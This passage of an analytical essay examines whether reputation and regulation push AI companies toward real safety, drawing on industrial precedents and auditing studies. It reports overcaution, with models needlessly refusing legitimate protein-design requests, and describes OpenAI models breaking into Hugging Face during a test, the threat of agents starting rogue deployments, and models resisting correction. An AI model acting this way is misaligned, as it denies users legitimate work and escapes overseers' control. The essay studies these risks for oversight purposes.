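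xAI's repair was also incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes reports that the changes covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant on X, and that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images of real people on the morning of 15 January. If those reports are right, xAI dealt with the most visible part of the problem first. Ofcom welcomed the change that day but continued its investigation.

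### Why did ChatGPT get parental controls?

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and made him emotionally dependent on it. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* (Belanger, 2025) reports that OpenAI publicly promised the same day to do better at helping people "when they need it most".

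A week later OpenAI announced parental controls. Parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, turn off features, receive certain notifications and influence how ChatGPT responded (Yu, 2025, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*). OpenAI has since made the controls available to all users, and The Decoder reports that the company also began routing emotionally charged messages to stricter models.

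OpenAI then went beyond controls that parents have to switch on. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on 16 September, it said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. It planned to estimate which users were under 18 and give them extra protection automatically. OpenAI announced that the system had launched in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published on 20 January, just under five months after the Raines sued.

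The two kinds of pressure are harder to separate here than in the Grok case, because the lawsuit created both. It threatened OpenAI with damages and publicized what the Raines believed had happened to their son. OpenAI responded before any court had ruled, so it wasn't obeying an order, but it may have wanted to show future judges that it had acted promptly. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025.

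The damages from one case would probably not be enough to explain such a broad response. A $100 million award would have cost OpenAI less than two days' revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. A long series of cases, or a law restricting teenagers' access to chatbots, could cost much more. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three OpenAI posts on teenagers in about two weeks, which suggests that the company also wanted people to know about its work on teen safety. Legal requirements could also delay protection. OpenAI launched age prediction later in the European Union to allow for the rules there.

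The title of Belanger's article indicates that some customers objected to the new protections. Age prediction makes such objections hard to avoid because it misclassifies some users. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults, while 10 teenagers would keep full access.

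OpenAI's response was fast and fairly expensive, but its announcements don't show whether fewer teenagers came to harm. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the system fails to identify teenagers, how many families use the controls, and what happens to users after ChatGPT sends a warning. Even if the features work well, they came after the death that drew attention to the danger. Reputation can therefore give a company a strong reason to prevent another tragedy but too little reason to look for the danger before the first one.

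### Which subjects do companies research?

Published research gives some idea of what companies were looking for before these scandals. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, which gave the companies 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

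Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to particular risks and settings. The last column of this table is calculated from their counts. Companies wrote 30% of all the papers, so a figure well below 30% means they gave a subject proportionally less attention than universities did.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
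| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Influence on behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 13% |

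The top and bottom of the table fit the coverage ratio. Customers notice when a model invents a court case or writes code that doesn't run, and they know which company to blame. Misinformation spreads among people who may never have used the model and can't tell where the misinformation came from. Medicine fits less well, since hospitals are customers and their patients can suffer serious harm, but universities often have their own hospitals to work with. The copyright figure is based on only five papers.

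The companies published 67 papers on these subjects. Strauss and colleagues give this as 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just those on safety, compared with 6% at universities. Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release.

None of the papers on influencing behaviour dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued another chatbot company, Character.ai, over such harms. Five months after the sample ended, the Raines alleged that ChatGPT had fostered emotional dependency. The gap is striking, but a keyword search can miss relevant papers, and companies may not publish everything they study. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies have economic and reputational reasons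 to play down what they find. If they are right, a count of papers would understate a company's research most on the subjects that embarrass it.

Strauss and colleagues also attribute the pattern partly to researchers' beliefs about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the coverage ratio. Few customers would have asked for work on controlling machines cleverer than people, although aligning a model does make it more useful to them, and Strauss and colleagues note that alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent.

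### What happens before a model reaches customers?

A company's own staff and AI agents often use a model before customers do. The agents may write code, run experiments and have access to valuable files, but outsiders don't see this work unless something goes badly wrong.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI, examined this kind of internal deployment at several AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. This does not mean that they started one.

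In July, the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the incident the week before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face was the victim and could report the break-in itself. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

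In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their outside test began on 21 July. OpenAI now monitors them, as it explains in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It is unclear how much the test contributed to this change, because OpenAI was already changing its systems and was also responding to the break-in. But the gap fits what we would expect of a safeguard that customers can't see. Monitoring training runs matters for safety because a model can learn or do something dangerous long before its release.

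OpenAI has also begun to publish some of what it finds. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) included six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months. These reports make hidden failures more visible, and OpenAI has little to gain from publishing embarrassing examples except trust. But it still decides which cases to investigate and how to describe them.

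### What did BP's injury rate miss?

BP's management of its Texas City refinery is the closest industrial precedent for a company focusing on the wrong danger. Before the 2005 explosion there, BP took its falling injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the larger risks. On an urgent recommendation from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP then set up an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety covers accidents such as falls. Process safety, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007), involves preventing leaks and similar failures that can lead to an explosion.

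In a statement quoted by CBS News, the panel credited BP with significant improvements in personal safety but said the company had not emphasised process safety. The panel found serious deficiencies at all five of BP's American refineries.

BP could not have learned much from the absence of explosions either. Suppose a well-run refinery has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and a neglected one has a 5% chance. Over ten years, the well-run refinery has about a 90% chance of avoiding an explosion, and the neglected one has about a 60% chance. After a clean decade, managers at either refinery could easily believe they had been careful.

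Measuring the right things helps only if managers act on the results. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007) explains that BP tracked some figures relevant to process safety but did not understand or accept what they meant. The Baker Panel wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's board for five years. The Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to appoint an additional director with expertise in process safety and to adopt new indicators.

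An AI company could make BP's mistake by counting offensive answers and user complaints. Those figures might improve every month while its agents gained access to more files and nobody checked what they did there. An agent that tries and fails to use a password without permission might be the equivalent of a small leak. The company could count such attempts, find out why they happened and tell its board, even if no customer was harmed. The comparison is limited because engineers understand how corroded pipes fail much better than anyone understands how an advanced model might escape control.

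### Why do companies work on biological misuse and loss of control?

Biological misuse and loss of control are prominent in the leading companies' tests, filters and research, although the coverage ratio predicts that companies will spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Even if the companies are still doing too little, they do more about these two risks than about many other harms that are hard to trace.

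Companies differ greatly in how they treat biological misuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 requests for clearly harmful help with biology, five times each. All four of Anthropic's Claude models refused every time, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Safeguards can also differ greatly within a company. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused only eight times, perhaps because OpenAI judged it less dangerous. These results are from May 2026 and don't describe the newest models.

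There are several possible explanations for why some companies do so much.

Founders' beliefs best explain the work that began early. Dario Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI years before he had a company to protect, and Strauss and colleagues trace much alignment research to people who feared catastrophe. Beliefs can also explain effort that customers never see. They explain the refusals less completely, because companies with quite different public attitudes to safety got the same perfect score.

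Staff pressure probably adds to the effect of those beliefs. An AI researcher who worries about losing control of a model can refuse to work on it or join a competitor, and more than a thousand employees have publicly asked for help slowing development. A company with few such employees would face much less pressure.

Expected regulation gives companies a more selfish reason. A company that already tests for dangerous abilities will find it easier to comply with a law requiring the tests, and may persuade legislators to copy its methods. But Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian providers in refusals of harmless biology requests. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the sample was small and companies may also expect laws in the foreign countries where they sell their models.

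Brand matters most for companies that sell themselves as careful. If Anthropic helped someone make a weapon, customers might judge it more harshly than a company that had never promised much. The risk of that backlash could explain Anthropic's strict filters, but it doesn't explain well the safety work that Anthropic doesn't publicise.

The coverage ratio may also be less discouraging than it looks, because a company has to worry about small disasters as well as enormous ones. Suppose a model helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills 20 people. If we value each life at $10 million, the harm is $200 million. If there is a 50% chance that investigators would trace the attack to the model, and the company would then lose $10 billion of its value, its expected loss is $5 billion. That gives a coverage ratio of 25. A filter that the company buys to prevent this small attack might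 also stop one that would kill millions.

The same reasoning applies to some losses of control. OpenAI slowed its training after a break-in that was far from catastrophic. The following month it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Small failures can therefore give a company reason to prevent large ones, provided the two have similar causes and the small ones come first. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would not produce small failures first.

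Founders' beliefs and staff pressure probably explain most of the early research on loss of control. Fear of a small, traceable attack seems at least as important in explaining work on preventing biological misuse, since even a company that cared little about catastrophe would have good reason to avoid helping a murderer.

Theft of model weights hurts a company even if the public never finds out, because a rival that steals a model gets the results of expensive research almost for nothing. The company therefore has a reason apart from reputation to pay for guards and access controls. Even so, there was less public information on weight security than on any other White House commitment.

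Self-interest still covers only part of the danger. Suppose the theft of a model would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales but do $20 billion of damage to other people. The company would have reason to spend at most a twentieth of what the protection is worth to society. Its incentive to protect the model also weakens once it has a better one to sell, even though criminals could still use the old one. A company that publishes its weights has no secret to protect.

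### Do companies overprotect the risks that embarrass them?

A coverage ratio above 1 gives a company reason to be too careful. The most common sign would be a chatbot that refuses harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks "How to kill a python process". The user wants to stop a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" might refuse to help.

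The leading companies seem to have largely fixed this simple kind of needless refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that the classic tests of needless refusal were "close to saturated", meaning they leave little room for improvement. Weidener and colleagues note that companies now compete openly to have fewer false refusals. Customers notice a useless refusal and can easily try another chatbot, so concern for reputation has probably helped to reduce the needless refusals it may once have encouraged.

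Scientists still have much more trouble with refusals. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 groups of three. Each group repeated the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous organism, and one from a highly dangerous organism or toxin. In one group, the model had to design a protein that would bind to a target. The target was a human protein involved in cell growth in the first request and a more dangerous one in the other two. Refusal rates on the 141 requests ranged from less than 1% to about 95%, depending on the model.

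A high refusal rate could reflect either caution about dangerous work or a refusal to discuss biology at all. To separate them, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J:

J = share of the most dangerous group refused − share of the harmless group refused

J is the percentage of the most dangerous requests that a model refuses minus the percentage of harmless requests that it refuses, expressed as a decimal. A model that refuses 90% of both has a J of 0, because it doesn't distinguish between them. A model that refuses 80% of the most dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones has a J of 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions but didn't detect dangerous requests any better, which implies that it refused more harmless ones.

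Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals came with the same safety-policy reason, which suggests that a general filter was blocking requests before the model could consider them properly. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, with large uncertainty. Refusing requests in the most dangerous group isn't always right either, since those requests also described legitimate research. A scientist might need a protein that binds to a toxin to make an antidote, for example. A model with a high J therefore distinguishes between the groups, but doesn't necessarily make the best decision for every scientist.

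The clearest evidence of needless refusals comes from biology, even though the ratio for a catastrophe would lead us to expect too little caution there. The small-attack example makes this less surprising. Biologists are also a small share of most companies' customers, so they may have less influence than the many people who complain when a chatbot won't help with ordinary tasks.

Some needless refusals may be worth their cost. If each one wasted $100 of a scientist's time, a million a year would cost $100 million. A filter that caused them would break even if it reduced the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. The filter would be harder to defend if dangerous users could switch to a model with weaker safeguards, or if a better filter could stop them while letting the scientists through.

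## What makes a safeguard adopted for show start to work?

A company that wants to look careful usually has to hire people who know something about safety and say in public what it will do. Even if its leaders didn't plan on it, the new staff may insist on doing the job they were hired for, and critics can quote the company's promises back at it years later.

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes how a method adopted for show came into real use at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency's leaders officially adopted a new method of allocating money but kept dividing it up in the old way. To keep up appearances, they recruited staff trained in the new method. The recruits believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such a change happens, and here the change depended on a shift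 in who held power.

*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes a more disruptive way this can happen, based on two years of observation in an American elementary school. The school had long professed accountability while letting teachers work much as they liked. Then a new principal began to monitor classrooms and enforce the rules. Practice came to match policy, but the teachers called the result "turmoil". Their compliance didn't show that the rules were good, and a rule that misses its purpose does more damage when people have to follow it. Enforcement can also improve little besides appearances. In a later study of teacher evaluations, Duncan found that principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show" for the formal observation, which matched district policy but not their everyday teaching.

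*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) examines the promises banks made under the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for financing large projects. It draws on 42 interviews and more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. At first the banks mostly talked about how many of them had signed. Campaigners answered that signing took little more than a press release, and interviewees described ways round the rules, such as relabelling a project loan as ordinary corporate finance. From about 2007, the banks talked more about training, reporting and carrying out the principles, which campaigners had been demanding.

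A bank that has publicly accepted a standard finds it awkward to admit ignoring it, which Haack and colleagues call "moral entrapment". Some interviewees also compared the principles to a Trojan horse, because they brought in sustainability specialists who then worked with campaigners outside the banks to push for more. Banks that had refused to sign feared that the principles "may get out of control", which suggests that they didn't see signing as an empty gesture.

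The study tracked only what banks said, though, so it offers no direct evidence that any one bank changed what it financed. A bank could learn to talk about implementation, as it had talked about signing, without changing its financing.

AI companies provide examples of both outcomes. The Midas Project could accuse xAI and OpenAI of breaking their own rules only because the companies had published them, and the accusations forced both to explain themselves. But entrapment works only while a company keeps its promise in place, and several have rewritten theirs. Hired specialists don't always gain influence. OpenAI's Superalignment team had two prominent leaders and a public pledge of computing power, but it lasted less than a year. The specialists in the agency Tilcsik studied gained influence because the people above them were losing power.

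### Auditors who don't work for the company they audit

Outside checks are supposed to help when people inside a company have too little influence to make a safeguard work. Certification under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, had no detectable effect on emissions, but its auditors mainly checked procedures. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors had to measure the pollution itself, and their reports were still unreliable until researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

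A 1996 court order required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was meant to visit three times a year and take samples. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants typically paid about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

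The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee of about $900 that covered the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
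- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants didn't know there might be a recheck. The table gives estimates across all the pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
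| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that the recheck found within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, the false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Under the new system, some false readings continued, with 39% of auditors' readings in that range compared with 14% of the rechecks.

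In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement when they compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The new rules stopped auditors from winning business through a reputation for leniency.

The plants under the new system then cut their pollution. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Accurate reports might have changed much less where nobody acted on them.

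The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, better-paid auditors can take the money without auditing properly, and rechecks alone do little if a plant can still pick a lenient auditor the next year. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

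### When do companies police themselves?

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn which of those that promised to police themselves then complied better with the law.

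Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because inspecting a plant often is different from threatening to fine it unless it signs up. A company that joins only to escape a fine gets what it wanted by joining, so it has less reason to follow through. Companies that volunteer without a threat may also have been more willing to begin with, in which case the absence of a threat is more a sign of their willingness than a cause of it.

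Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel therefore conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short adds that activists can be "another source of surveillance".

The finding about competitors is encouraging for AI laws that cover the whole industry. The finding about poor records is discouraging for voluntary pledges, because the companies with the lowest safety grades would deserve the least trust to keep them. The plants' record also suggests that regulators should monitor companies without explicitly threatening them. When the White House collected its commitments from AI companies in 2023, it made no explicit threat, but it didn't monitor the companies either.

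### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

Companies that share a reputation may watch one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators concluded that another accident anywhere could end the industry, and before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

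The institute sends teams, often including staff borrowed from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them among the operators' chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who understand the grade and could suffer from the plant's problems. Operators also face financial pressure. Their mutual insurer takes the institute's assessments into account, and federal law makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. This kind of reputation protects against dangers that customers can't see, because the people judging the plants are experts with inside access.

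AI companies have some of the same reasons to worry about each other. A disaster caused by one model could lead governments to restrict all of them, and most people know little about how the companies differ, just as they once didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 2026 several companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

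So far, though, AI companies have often benefited from a rival's trouble. Claude's downloads jumped when users were angry with OpenAI. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in November Anthropic still raised a record sum from investors. Electricity companies in 1979 mostly served their own regions and couldn't take each other's customers. They could also share lessons about a faulty valve without helping a rival, whereas an AI company that explains how it tests a model may reveal how the model was trained.

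Suppose an accident at one AI company would lead to new restrictions that cost each rival $50 billion, but each rival would also gain $60 billion in business from the company's former customers. The rivals would have no financial reason to prevent the accident. If the restrictions instead cost each rival $200 billion, they would have good reason to inspect one another. A catastrophe might well cost rivals more than they gain, but the smaller incidents that come before it tend to benefit them, so companies may not learn until late how much they could lose from one another's accidents. Government could give them a financial stake in one another's safety earlier, for example by making all frontier developers pay into a fund that compensates victims of any one of them.

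### METR's desks at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than its competitors in giving outsiders access. On 15 October 2026 it said it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, including by holding no shares in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

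The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

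Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it is a safety reason if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous. But a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and readers can't judge which redactions it justified.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is better evidence that the arrangement can embarrass the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

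Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the wording of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the speedup did exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference in certainty matters more than the trivial difference in numbers, and outsiders would probably never have learned about it without an evaluator who had read both versions.

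The comparison with Gujarat shows which parts of a strong audit are missing.

| | The reformed audits in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | A central fund | METR relies on donations |
| How much the evaluator sees | About a day at the plant, three times a year | Continuing access to internal tools |
| Who checks the evaluator | Colleges remeasure 20% of readings | No random rechecks, though Anthropic uses several evaluators |
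| Who gets the findings | The regulator | The public, after redactions |
| What can follow a bad report | Fines, closure, loss of electricity | Whatever Anthropic or public pressure decides |

Payment is less of a problem for METR than it was in Gujarat. METR has said in the past that it doesn't accept money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to models and computing credits. But it still depends on the companies for the access it needs to do its work.

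In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered "No" a month before the arrangement began, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

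METR's November review weakens the charge that its people are too friendly to disagree with Anthropic in public, but it doesn't resolve the concern about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away, as a company can with embedded evaluators. METR's earlier report on the risk of rogue agents had a similar limit. According to METR, the participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

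In an AI version of the Gujarat reform, developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign the evaluators, and a second team would repeat a random share of the tests. Repeating the tests may be the hardest part. Two laboratories can measure the same smoke with the same instrument, but two teams might disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they use different methods and define danger differently. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the related point in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so random assignment might often mean choosing between two or three organisations.

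### What do the new state laws check?

In the United States, laws on frontier AI have come from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the requirements in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes those in Illinois.

| Law | In effect from | Documents and reports | Checks on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
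| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework; report on serious incidents within 15 days | Legal duty to follow the framework; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework; report on serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

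A duty to publish a framework is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see whether the document exists, but it is also the least informative. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow what it has published and explain any important change, so the state can punish policy-practice decoupling. The law doesn't set the framework's content, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less, or by writing sentences as ambiguous as the one OpenAI and its critics disputed.

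SB 53 also covers some of what customers can't see. It requires large developers to regularly send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The state still depends on the company's own assessment, but a false summary would be much more serious than a flattering blog post.

Incident reports are more useful because they describe events instead of policies, but a company can report only the events it knows about. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the break-in at Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline doesn't help with an incident nobody has noticed, and a company with poor monitoring will have less to report. The fines are also small for these companies. At its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in $1 million in under twelve minutes. The publicity around a violation would probably hurt more than the penalty,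 so the law would still rely on reputation even though it was meant to cover what reputation neglects.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Gujarat's auditors were also independent, and they were qualified and could be disbarred, but under the old system they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and nobody repeats the auditor's work, Illinois will recreate most of the conditions that produced those false reports. Even honest auditors will miss the danger if they check only that a framework exists and that staff have signed the forms.

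### New York City's hiring law as a warning

A law can also fail because companies ignore it and nobody checks. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for sex and race bias, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched employers' websites as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for applicants. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its software does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such software, might have concluded that a manager's final say puts it outside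 the law, or might be ignoring its duty. Wright and co-authors call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in about two years, probably because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, it misdirected three-quarters of their calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

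Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem because they apply to a handful of very large companies that can hardly claim to be exempt. New York has already opened a register. But a developer may still have discretion over whether an event was serious enough to report, or whether a model's new ability triggers a stricter safeguard. If it reports nothing, outsiders again can't tell whether it behaved well or badly. The public is unlikely to notice a failure inside a company's own computers, so a regulator needs staff who go and look, as the colleges in Gujarat did, rather than waiting for complaints.

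### Safety claims in court

In October 2026 state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims. States can bring such suits without a special law on AI because they generally prohibit businesses from misleading consumers. A company that boasts about a safeguard can therefore face legal trouble if the safeguard doesn't exist or doesn't do what the company said. The attorneys general have not yet proven that OpenAI misled anyone.

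Court cases over broken safety promises could make such promises more credible, because a company that doesn't expect to keep its word would take a legal risk by making one. They can also reveal what companies leave out of their ordinary disclosures, since a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and test results.

Lawsuits over misleading safety claims have two weaknesses. The first is that vague claims are hard to disprove, so lawyers may advise companies to say less and to say it vaguely. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts the same reaction from well-regarded companies. State laws that require a published framework limit how little a company can disclose, which is a good reason to have both the laws and the lawsuits. The second weakness is that judges may be as easily satisfied by a long and impressive safety framework as many were by employers' anti-discrimination policies.

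### What happens to people who know?

Employees can tell outsiders whether a company follows its framework long before an incident or a lawsuit reveals it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's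 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The accounts are also partly compatible. A company has legitimate secrets, some of which would help thieves or attackers, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while trying to give an evaluator a fuller picture. Whatever OpenAI intended, colleagues who deal with evaluators now have a reason to say less. METR still published its critical findings about OpenAI's monitoring less than two weeks later, so the dismissals didn't completely stop evaluators from reporting problems.

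The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate, but they don't mention private evaluators. An engineer at a frontier company can therefore have firmer legal protection when writing to a government office than when answering an evaluator who works alongside them and is more likely to understand the answer. Until the law changes, evaluators will learn most from employees whose managers want them to talk. Legislators could extend the protection to employees who talk to evaluators the company has formally admitted, and require those evaluators to keep genuine secrets.
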